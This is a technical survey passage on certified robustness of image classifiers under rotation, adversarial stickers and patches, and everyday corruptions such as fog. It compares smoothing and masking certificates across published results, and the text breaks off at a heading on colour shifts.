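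Interpolation error appears even in a single row of pixels. Shifting the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting them another half pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Shifting the original row right by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two half-pixel shifts should give the same result as the whole-pixel shift, so the difference between them, 0.61 in the L2 norm, is the interpolation error. Shifting the original row half a pixel right and then half a pixel left also fails to restore it, giving 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.

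Fischer and colleagues handle the error with a second layer of smoothing. They compute a limit E on the L2 size of the interpolation error, then use ordinary pixel noise to make the inner classifier robust within a radius of E. The inner classifier then gives the same label to the twice-rotated and once-rotated images, so the proof for the angle holds. They use a limit that holds with high probability, because one that holds for every random angle would be hard to compute and very loose. They subtract the chance that the error exceeds E from the top label's share of the vote and add it to the runner-up's, which shrinks the certified range a little.

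The blur causes another difficulty in use, when the classifier receives only the attacker's version of the image. With an Lp ball this does not matter, because if the altured image is within 0.3 of the original, the original is within 0.3 of the altered image, and a certificate for either covers both. Rotation lacks this symmetry because turning the image back does not restore the original. A certificate for the rotated image may therefore not cover the original, and the two could have different labels.

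Fischer and colleagues offer two kinds of guarantee. For a distributional guarantee, they compute certificates on clean test images and report the share that hold. This share predicts how often similar images will withstand rotation, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image received in use. For an individual guarantee, they calculate upper and lower limits on every pixel of every original that could have produced the received image, then bound the interpolation error over that set. This is slower and gives looser bounds. They note that other certificates for rotation available at the time, whether based on smoothing or on linear bounds, were only distributional.

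The paper's main result is certified robustness to rotations of ±30° for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, which make it an easier test than full ImageNet.

### Covering the range with overlapping balls

Li and colleagues smooth over the transformation itself when applying it twice is the same as applying it once by a different amount, as with blurring or whole-pixel shifts. For rotation, they return to pixel noise. Rotating an image traces a curve through the space of all images, and one L2 ball covers only a short piece of that curve, so they use many overlapping balls to cover all of it.

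The method rotates the image to N evenly spaced angles across the range. It runs ordinary randomized smoothing on each rotated copy and checks that the label is the same as for the upright image. Let R be the smallest certified radius among the N copies, and let M be the largest distance from any rotation of the image within the range to its nearest copy. If M is less than R, every rotation in the range is within the certified radius of some copy, so the label is constant over the whole range. For the idealised stroke, a radius of 1.16 covers about 1.8° of rotation to each side, so copies can be about 3.6° apart, and around 18 of them would cover ±30°.

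M depends on infinitely many angles, so Li and colleagues bound it by sampling again at a finer scale. They divide each gap between neighbouring copies into n − 1 small steps and compute the squared distance from the image at each step to the copies at both ends of the gap. Between steps, they use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the squared distance can change per degree. The constant is a sum over all pixels. A pixel contributes more if it is far from the centre, because it moves further per degree, and if it passes over a high-contrast part of the picture. The measured distances plus the largest possible change between steps give an upper limit on M.

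Using two scales saves a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 rotated copies of each image and 200 finer angles in each gap between them, about 111,000 angles in total. Only the 556 copies have to go through the smoothed classifier, which may need up to 10,000 noisy versions of each. The finer angles require only rotating the image and measuring distances, which took under two seconds per image on average. These distances don't depend on the network, so they can be reused for other classifiers.

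They tested 500 images from each collection. For comparison, they ran their strongest attacks on both the certified classifier and an ordinary network of the same design.

| Images and range of angles | Certified accuracy | Certified classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
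| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

On digits and small photographs, the certified classifier is much harder to fool over wide ranges. On ImageNet, it is certified for 30.4% of images, but under attack it is barely more accurate than the ordinary network, which is certified for none. When Li and colleagues let the attacker resize ImageNet photographs by up to 30%, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 49.8% compared with the certified classifier's 36.4%. An untried attack might lower the ordinary network's accuracy further, but no attack within the certified range can push the certified classifier below its certified accuracy, apart from the 0.1% risk that comes with sampling. In the same comparison, the method of Fischer and colleagues reached 16% on full ImageNet at ±30°, and only against randomly chosen rotations.

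Whole-pixel shifts are easier to certify because there are finitely many of them. To cover every shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction, a defender can run the classifier on all 49 versions of the image. If the label never changes, this proves that the classifier is robust to those shifts on that image. With smoothing, Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 100 pixels, nearly half the width of the picture. Their method fills the gap at the edge with a mirror image of the picture.

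### Proofs without sampling noise

Another group of methods bounds each pixel's value as a function of the angle, without voting. As the image turns, each pixel's value follows a curve. The verifier draws one straight line below the curve and another above it, then carries these lines through the network using linear bounds similar to those in CROWN-IBP. To place the lower line, it computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fits a line just under them. The curve may still dip below the line between samples, so the verifier uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the dip and lowers the line by that amount.

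A single straight line fits a wavy curve badly, so *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used several connected segments instead. This settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The alternative is to split the range of angles into short intervals and prove robustness on each one separately, which requires a fast method. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the calculation so that a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. This cut the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds for MNIST digits at ±30°.

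Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues' method certified 86% of 100 test digits over ±30° using intervals of 6°. With intervals of 1° it certified 98%, every digit that the network labelled correctly before rotation. On CIFAR-10 it certified 65% of images at ±10°, where the network labelled 74% of the upright images correctly. On TinyImageNet, which has smaller pictures drawn from ImageNet, it certified 18% at ±5° with a network that had no special training for rotation. These proofs carry no sampling risk, but they cover narrower ranges and smaller pictures than the smoothing results. The researchers did not attempt full-size ImageNet photographs, so their figures do not replace the 30.4% from smoothing.

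### Camera movement and other unproved changes

All these certificates apply to images rotated by software. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) defines a geometric transformation as a combination of a rule for moving points, a rule for interpolating between pixels, and an adjustment of pixel intensity. A certificate is valid only for the rules used in its proof, over a stated range. For example, a certificate for rotations within ±30° doesn't cover a rotation of 31° or any resizing.

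It also does not cover most of the ways a camera can move. If a camera rotates about the direction it is pointing (roll), the picture rotates. If it turns sideways (yaw) or tilts up or down (pitch), the perspective changes, so one side of a square sign appears longer than the other. Durand and colleagues extended the linear-bound method to these movements and applied it to networks from a competition for verification software, whose benchmarks mostly concern Lp changes. They checked 100 images from each collection. For turns of up to 5°, they verified 61% of MNIST digits under roll, 25% under yaw and 5% under pitch. For CIFAR-10, they verified 69% under roll, 7% under yaw and 10% under pitch. For networks that classify German traffic signs, they verified no images under any movement.

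These figures are the closest available to a direct test of Lp-benchmark networks under rotation, but they are not failure rates. An unverified image may have an angle that fools the network, or the bounds may be too loose to rule one out. On the traffic signs, 178 checks ran out of time. The results also depend on the size of the interval. Durand and colleagues verified 76% of digits for yaw of up to 1°, but none for yaw of up to 10° when the whole range was checked at once. They name splitting the range as the usual remedy, which is how Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues reached 98% on a different digit network, over a much wider range of flat rotation.

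Durand and colleagues tried to verify a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, which had been trained without any robustness method. They could verify only 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and 1% when it turned by up to 1°. These proofs assume that the lens distortion is known and, when the camera changes position, that the scene is flat and nothing in it passes in front of anything else.

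Rotating an image also leaves empty corners, and the certificate assumes a particular rule for filling them. For CIFAR-10 images under yaw of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues verified 34% with black filling and 42% with a mirror image of the picture. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with one kind of filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. Li and colleagues black out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about 21% of a square picture, so their certificate applies to a classifier that receives images without corners. A photograph taken with a tilted camera has more of the scene in its corners and involves no interpolation between the pixels of an earlier photograph, so it will rarely match the software's version exactly.

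A certificate can allow for some mismatch by covering a small pixel change on top of the rotation. Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of ImageNet photographs against any combination of a rotation within ±30°, a brightness change within ±20% and an extra L2 change of 0.05. An L2 change of that size can alter one colour value of one pixel by about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255.

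## Adversarial glasses, stickers and patches

A sticker takes an image out of the certified ball by changing a few pixels by a large amount, whereas a rotation changes pixels all over the picture. Researchers call the region altered by the sticker a patch. People can see the sticker but still recognise the object, so the true label stays the same. An attacker can also print the sticker and put it on a real object, without access to the image file.

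Mahmood Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames with a printed pattern that fools face recognition. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs to make a classifier read them as a different sign, such as a speed limit sign. Tom Brown and colleagues made a universal patch, a single sticker that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label to any object it is stuck on.

### The size of a pair of glasses

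Suppose the glasses cover 6.5% of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, or about 9,784 of its 150,528 values. If the attacker changes each of these values by 0.5, half the pixel range, the L2 size of the change is 0.5 × √9,784, or about 49. Certified L2 radii for photographs are usually near 1. The change's L∞ size is 0.5, while the usual L∞ radius is about 0.03.

Even a one-pixel patch can fall outside these balls. Turning one black pixel white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, an L2 change of √3, or about 1.73. This is more than the radius of 1.16 in the worked example of randomized smoothing.

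### Smoothed classifiers against glasses and stickers

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether defences built for Lp changes also work against these attacks. They trained smoothed classifiers at noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with 1,000 noisy copies per image. They also trained networks adversarially against L∞ changes.

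The first task was to recognise the faces of ten people, which an undefended network did with 98.9% accuracy. The attack could change only the pixels of the glasses frames, which covered 6.5% of the image, and refined their pattern over up to 300 steps. At every noise level, the smoothed classifiers' accuracy fell below 20% under fairly weak versions of the attack and often to nearly 0 under strong ones. The best adversarially trained networks ended below 40% accuracy under attack and scored under 70% even without one.

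Even if all 1,000 noisy copies received the same label at σ = 1, smoothing could certify a radius of only about 2.5, far below 49.

The second task used 40 images of stop signs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Smoothing did better here, though its results varied so much that Wu and colleagues averaged them over five random seeds. The table gives the share of stop signs that the best version of each defence still recognised after a given number of attack steps.

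| Defence | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Training on adversarial rectangles | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

Smoothing sometimes lowered accuracy against universal patches. When a patch covered 5% of a face image, the undefended network was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right 81.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 26.6% when the patch covered 20% of the image.

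To explain the poor results, Wu and colleagues tested whether the defences had failed to make the networks robust to anything or had made them robust to the wrong changes. They attacked the same kinds of classifier with the Lp changes the defences were built to resist. On faces, an L2 change of 3 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 3.2%, while the smoothed classifiers kept between 53.0% and 83.0%, depending on the noise level. An L∞ change of 8/255 reduced the undefended network to 0%, while the best adversarially trained network kept 73.6%. These results support the explanation that the defences made the networks robust to the wrong changes.

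The evidence from traffic signs is weaker. Under an L2 change of 1, smoothed classifiers scored between 55.7% and 76.1%, compared with 25.8% for the undefended network. Under a change of 3, the best of them scored 26.2%. A change of 3 is more severe on these small images because it is spread over far fewer pixels. The L2 attacks also went no higher than 3, while the glasses can change an image by up to about 49, so this comparison does not show how much of the damage comes from the shape of the change and how much from its size.

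Wu and colleagues simulated all of these attacks by altering digital images, ignoring the problems of printing a pattern and photographing it from many angles. They regard their figures as a lower bound on how well the defences would do against physical attacks, because a real attacker also has to solve those problems.

Wu and colleagues defended against these attacks by training the network on a simplified version of them. They slid a grey rectangle over each training image to find the position where it did the most harm, filled it with adversarial noise, and trained the network to give the correct label anyway. This raised accuracy on attacked stop signs to 90.5%, but accuracy on clean traffic signs of all kinds fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. On faces, a network trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the image was 97.2% accurate when a universal patch covered 15%, but only 24.2% accurate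 when the patch covered 25%. The method does not prove that a classifier is robust, and they left open whether one could be certified against such rectangles.

### Voting over narrow bands

A certificate against patches replaces the ball with the set of all images an attacker can make by choosing one region of limited size, anywhere in the picture, and filling it with any pixel values. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, certify robustness over this set by basing each vote on only a limited part of the image.

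Levine and Feizi first tried an existing certificate for the L0 norm, whose base classifier sees only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time. It gave poor results on patches because it has to allow for altered pixels scattered anywhere, and because random pixels give the network little to recognise. They then blanked out all but a narrow vertical band of the image. The network labels every possible band, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

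In an image 32 columns wide, a band 4 columns wide can start at any column, wrapping around at the right edge, so there are 32 votes. If an attacker places a patch 5 columns wide over columns 11 to 15, the first band to overlap it starts at column 8 and covers columns 8 to 11, and the last starts at column 15. Only the 8 bands starting at columns 8 to 15 contain any altered pixels, so the patch can change at most 8 votes. In general, this limit is the patch width plus the band width minus one, here 5 + 4 − 1.

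In the worst case, all 8 votes that the attacker can change move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A vote of 25 to 7 would become 17 to 15, so the label stays the same. A vote of 23 to 9 could become 15 to 17, so the method issues no certificate. When the lead is exactly 16, the attack can force a tie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule decides whether the certificate holds.

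The classifier can count every vote because there are only 32 bands, so its certificate has no sampling risk, unlike that of ordinary randomized smoothing. This is why the method is called "(de)randomized". The L0 method cannot count every vote, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from an MNIST digit.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of test images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. An earlier method by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, which used interval bound propagation, certified 30.3%, with 47.8% clean accuracy. On MNIST, the earlier method certified more images, 60.4% compared with 52.4%. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of photographs against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Clean accuracy was only 44.6%, because a narrow strip often does not show enough to identify an object.

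PatchGuard, a later defence, uses networks in which each internal feature depends on a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. It certified 26.0% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Its accuracy on unpatched photographs was 54.6%, still far below the 80% to 90% of undefended networks at the time.

### Hiding the patch with masks

Masking lets the network see almost the whole image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the image with a blank square, labels what remains, and repeats this with the square in other positions. If the squares are large and close enough together, at least one hides the patch completely, even though the defender does not know where it is.

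For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph, the default settings give a six-by-six grid of 36 masks, each 64 by 64 pixels. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so a patch that extends beyond one mask fits inside the next.

PatchCleanser first labels the 36 masked copies. If they all receive the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask to it. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no copy does, it returns the majority label.

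The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. Now suppose that an attacker adds a patch:

- The copy whose mask hides the patch is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, so it gets the true label. The first round therefore cannot agree on a wrong label.
- A copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the true label.
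- If the majority label is wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch is among those that differ from it. Every second mask leaves this copy with the true label, so it passes and PatchCleanser returns the true label.

Using a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on unpatched images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network undefended. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image. The main drawback is the computation required. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that strong patch certificates typically require 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network, and they offer a family of defences that trade some robustness for speed.

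### Patch certificates in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. The method uses one round of masking, with masks arranged so that a fixed number of them, six in the main experiments, completely cover each possible patch. If the masked copies receive different labels and some label appears exactly six times, the method outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

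This voting rule appears to have a gap. Suppose six of 100 masked copies hide the patch. An attacker might find a patch for which a seventh copy also gets the true label and the other 93 all get the same wrong one. No label then appears exactly six times, so the wrong majority wins. Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover every patch often enough, but those theorems do not rule out this outcome. The 75.5% figure is therefore less well supported than PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which rests on a complete proof.

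Certified accuracy usually describes clean test images, but a classifier in use may receive an image that already carries a patch. PatchCleanser may recover the true label of such an image but cannot certify that label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness and proves that earlier masking methods in general share it. If the clean image was certified, the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the true label, but the unmasked patched image gets a wrong one. This disagreement blocks the certificate.

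MRCert applies up to four masks and uses different tests for images that seem clean and images that seem patched. Its developers attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with real patches and examined those that fooled the undefended network. MRCert returned the true label with a certificate for 35.1% of them with 16-pixel-wide patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel-wide patches. PatchCURE certified none in either case, though it recovered the true label more often.

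The added protection lowers certified accuracy on clean images. The table compares methods on ImageNet with patches of about 32 by 32 pixels. VOT is a recent method derived from band voting. Zhou and colleagues measured the results for VOT, PatchCURE and MRCert.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Band voting (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard (2021) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
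| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE (2023) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT (2024) | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| CertMask (2025) | 84.5% | 75.5%, with a gap in the voting rule |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Some defences guarantee only a warning when a patch causes a wrong label. This is easier to certify, but an attacker can disable the classifier by making it warn all the time. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended such guarantees to images whose masked copies do not all get the true label, provided the network has low confidence in the wrong labels. For 2% patches on ImageNet, this narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. The detector also warns whenever the network has low confidence in its label for any masked copy, so some harmless images trigger warnings.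 *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended masking certificates to classifiers that give one image several labels.

### Size, shape and number of patches

A masking certificate assumes that the defender knows the largest patch an attacker will use. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, call this assumption impractical because real attackers do not disclose the size of their patches. If the defender's estimate is too low, the certificate does not apply. A high estimate reduces certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's falls from about 62% to 46% when it is prepared for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and the real ones are 32 by 32.

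Most certificates also assume a square patch. Xiang and colleagues relaxed this assumption with masks of six shapes, which together cover every rectangle containing up to 1% of the pixels, from a thin line across the whole image to a square. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for all these rectangles. Glasses are hard to mask even though the frames take up 6.5% of the image, because a rectangle that hides them also hides the eyes. The frames also stretch across most of the face, so they would touch a large share of the vertical bands in a band vote.

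The number of patches matters even more. In the example with 32 bands, two patches of width 5, side by side and far enough apart, can change 16 of the 32 votes, so even a unanimous vote could become a tie. Masking has to try every combination of mask positions. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of photographs against two patches each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify a single 224 by 224 image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

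*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) ignores the limit of one patch and spreads many small pieces over the image, so that no single mask can hide them all. When the pieces covered 3% of an ImageNet photograph, PatchCleanser's accuracy was about 10% or 11%, depending on the size of its masks. At 6% coverage it was about 1%. Attacks that used a single patch of 3% left it between 78% and 91%. The stop-sign method of Eykholt and colleagues also uses several separate stickers, but at 3% coverage it left PatchCleanser with 56% to 63%, because masking some of the stickers often stopped the rest from working. A scattered attack therefore also has to work when some of its pieces are hidden.

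Many of the wrong answers also passed PatchCleanser's certification check. At 3% coverage, 38% to 50% of the attacked images were both mislabelled and certified, and at 12% coverage the figure was 76% to 87%. These are spoofed certificates, meaning valid certificates for inputs that an attack has caused the classifier to mislabel. The classifier gave all the masked copies the same label, which proves that one further patch could not change the label, but the label was already wrong. Xiang and colleagues designed the check for test images with known true labels and wrote that they did not aim to guarantee the labels of individual images in deployment.

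He and colleagues also tried PatchCleanser with two masks at a time, but this raised its accuracy against 3% coverage to only about 16%. Full certification needs about 198,000 network runs per image with two masks and about 25 million with three. Training on adversarial rectangles, as Wu and colleagues proposed, did not stop the attack either. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 29.6% at 3% coverage and 0.9% at 12%.

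The researchers had full access to the network they attacked, and only 45.3% of the attacked images they made for one network succeeded against another. To test the attack with real stickers, they printed two street-sign pictures from ImageNet, stuck the prints on a wall, added the stickers by hand, and filmed the result from different angles and distances and in different light. Without stickers, PatchCleanser labelled all 1,000 sampled video frames correctly. With stickers covering 12% of the picture, it labelled at most 2.4% correctly. The stickers took about half an hour to prepare and one or two minutes to apply.

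## Fog, brightness and other everyday image changes

Fog, frost on the lens or file compression can move an image outside the certified ball without anyone attacking the classifier. These changes alter most of the pixels at once, so an Lp certificate rarely covers them. A slight brightening falls outside an L2 ball for the same reason.

The classifier can compute a new certificate for the foggy photograph. This certificate is as valid as any other, but its radius may be small or its label wrong, and how often this happens can't be inferred from results on clean test photographs. Sun and colleagues measured it in 2021, and a revised version appeared in 2022 as *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*. They used CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

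### Average certified radius

Sun and colleagues scored each classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over all test images, counting mislabeled images as zero. If three images have radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 but the classifier mislabels the third, the average is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or 0.5. A lower score can therefore result from smaller radii, more wrong labels, or both.

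The score has a known bias towards easy images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the radius grows very fast as the vote approaches unanimity. At σ = 1, raising the winning share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. The paper also proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier would be right on one tenth of the images. With the usual 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, each of those images would get the maximum radius of about 0.95. The classifier would then score about 0.095, so scores near that level are little evidence of robustness.

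### Certificates for corrupted photographs

Sun and colleagues tested three ways of training the base classifier, all at σ = 0.25. The first is Cohen and colleagues' method, plain training on noisy images. SmoothAdv adds adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a reward for larger certified radii. The table gives certified radii for some of the corruptions, averaged over five severities with 500 images at each.

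| Test images | Noise training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 0.448 | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Low contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

The corruptions fall into three groups according to how finely they vary across the image. The high-frequency group, which contains pixelation, JPEG compression and three kinds of pixel noise, lowered the noise-trained classifier's score by only 6% on average. The middle group, blurs and elastic distortion, lowered it by 23%. The low-frequency group, the last five rows of the table, lowered it by 35%.

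The results behind that last average vary widely. Low contrast cut the score by 70% and fog by 59%, but snow cut it by 15% and brightness by 5%, less than pixelation did. At the highest severity, the largest fall for any training method on the low-frequency group as a whole was 54%. (One caption in the 2021 version gives 56%, which the 2022 version corrects to 54%.) Sun and colleagues also cite a drop of 35% to 75% on low-frequency corruptions for the noise-trained classifier alone, but the drop for brightness, averaged over its severities, is well below that range.

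*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) later repeated the test with 100 images per corruption and severity. It also reported accuracy, which makes it possible to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of smaller radii. The noise-trained classifier correctly labelled 76.6% of clean photographs, 71.0% of brightened ones, 52.4% of foggy ones and 39.4% of low-contrast ones. On nearly half of the foggy photographs, the user would get a wrong label or none. Dividing the average certified radius by the accuracy gives the mean radius among correctly labelled images, which was about 0.55 for clean photographs and 0.38 for foggy ones. Fog therefore reduced both the accuracy and the mean radius of correctly labelled images by about a third.

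### Broad changes and fine ones

Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the noise in the training images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some of which vary slowly across the picture and some from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their strength in the slow waves and very little in the fast ones, while pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency. The noise therefore obscures fine detail but barely affects broad shapes. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine-grained changes and rely on broad areas of light and dark, which fog alters.

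Training with noise rarely exposes the network to broad changes in brightness. At σ = 0.25, noise typically moves a single pixel value by about 0.25. Over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the random changes mostly cancel, so the block's average typically moves by only 0.25/8, or about 0.03. A haze that raises the average by 0.1 moves it more than three times as far as the noise typically did in training.

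To test whether the problem was specific to CIFAR-10-C, Sun and colleagues added one wave at a time to clean photographs. Every wave had an L2 norm of 4, so the waves differed only in pattern. For each wave, they computed the average certified radius over 200 photographs. This average stayed large for high-frequency waves, but for waves of middle to low frequency it was always below 0.3 under all three training methods.

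They also argue that the foggy and low-contrast photographs were not simply too hard, because the best uncertified networks kept high accuracy on every group at every severity. This shows that the photographs are recognisable, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in smoothing, because they picked those networks for their results on CIFAR-10-C and the networks did not have to classify images with added noise.

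The added noise matters most when contrast is low. A half-contrast photograph at σ = 0.25 is as noisy, relative to its contrast, as a full-contrast one at σ = 0.5, and even networks trained for σ = 0.5 labelled only 65.7% of clean photographs correctly in the experiments on confidence-aware training. Halving the contrast of all photographs also roughly halves the distances between them. The certified balls of two correctly labelled photographs from different classes cannot overlap, so the largest radii any classifier could certify must shrink too.

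Fog also reduces contrast, so some of the loss under fog and low contrast is probably unavoidable for any smoothed classifier at a fixed noise level. The brightness result fits this contrast explanation better than the frequency one. Brightening is about as broad as a change can be, but it leaves the differences between photographs mostly intact, and it did almost no harm. The single-wave test, in which contrast plays little part, supports the frequency explanation, so both effects probably contribute.

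Training on noise cannot be the only cause of the frequency pattern either. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with CROWN-IBP, which trains on computed bounds instead of noisy images. The share of photographs with a correct label certified at a radius of 0.25 fell from 39.1% on clean images to 37.0% on the high-frequency group and 24.9% on the low-frequency group. A smoothed network of the same design had almost the same proportional losses, falling from 65.0% to 61.6% and 42.8%.

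Low-frequency corruptions do not always defeat certified networks. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of networks with L∞ certificates from interval-based training, tested them on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to handwritten digits. The certified networks kept more of their clean accuracy than an ordinary network did on every corruption except brightness, where both they and the adversarially trained networks failed. The benchmark reports consistent results for CIFAR-10-C. It measured accuracy, not certified radii, so a certified network may keep more of its accuracy on corrupted images than an ordinary one does and still lose much of its guarantee on them.

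### Training on a wider range of frequencies

A defender who knows the formula for an image change can sometimes certify against it directly, as Li and colleagues did for brightness, contrast and blur. Fog and frost have no such simple formula. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) instead guarantees a limit on how far accuracy over a whole population of images can fall when the population shifts by a given average distance, without limiting the change to any single image. The user still has to choose a measure of distance in which the shift is small.

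Sun and colleagues instead changed the training images. Their method, FourierMix, breaks a photograph into waves and multiplies the strength of each by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2, so slow waves change proportionally as much as fast ones. It also shifts the position of each wave by a small random amount. It then turns the waves back into a picture, blends it with a randomly rotated, shifted or stretched copy, and mixes several such blends with the original.

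Training with these images includes a consistency penalty, which applies when the network gives different outputs for noisy copies of one image and, at a second level, for FourierMix versions of the same photograph. The table gives average certified radii on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. AugMix is an older method that mixes transformed copies without regard to frequency.

| Training | Clean | High frequency | Middle | Low | Fog | Low contrast |
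|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| Noise, with consistency across noisy copies | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| AugMix, with both levels of consistency | 0.520 | 0.497 | 0.444 | 0.369 | 0.252 | 0.200 |
| FourierMix, with both levels of consistency | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.275 | 0.220 |

The full method raised the average over all 15 corruptions from 0.363 to 0.460, a gain of 26.7%. The second row, for a network trained without FourierMix images, shows about four fifths of that gain. On the low-frequency group, consistency across noisy copies accounts for just over half of the gain. In fog, the best classifier's score is still 49% below its clean score, compared with 59% before.

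Certified accuracy is a useful check because average certified radius favours easy images. At a radius of 0.25, a deeper noise-trained network had a certified accuracy of 65.4% on clean photographs and 44.6% on the low-frequency group. FourierMix raised these to 69.2% and 52.2%, but narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted photographs only from about 21 percentage points to 17.

In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which used σ = 0.5, fog nearly eliminated the certified radius. The noise-trained classifier's average radius was 0.600 on clean photographs, 0.027 at low contrast and 0.013 in fog. The best FourierMix classifier averaged 0.751 on clean photographs, but only 0.073 at low contrast and 0.041 in fog. Its average over all the corruptions was 0.399, compared with 0.395 for training with consistency alone.

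Gains on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. AutoAugment, a method that searches automatically for useful image changes, raised the average on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten corruptions. FourierMix with a consistency penalty reached 0.419 there. Sun and colleagues then built 192 test sets, each concentrated on a particular frequency, and FourierMix beat AugMix on them by an average of 11.8% when both used the same consistency penalty.

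They also tried adapting the trained network to the corruption. The smoothing proof requires a fixed base classifier, so they adapted the network once, on 500 corrupted images, before certifying it, instead of continuously as images arrived. The average certified radius fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 with one method and 0.357 with another.

### Colour shifts

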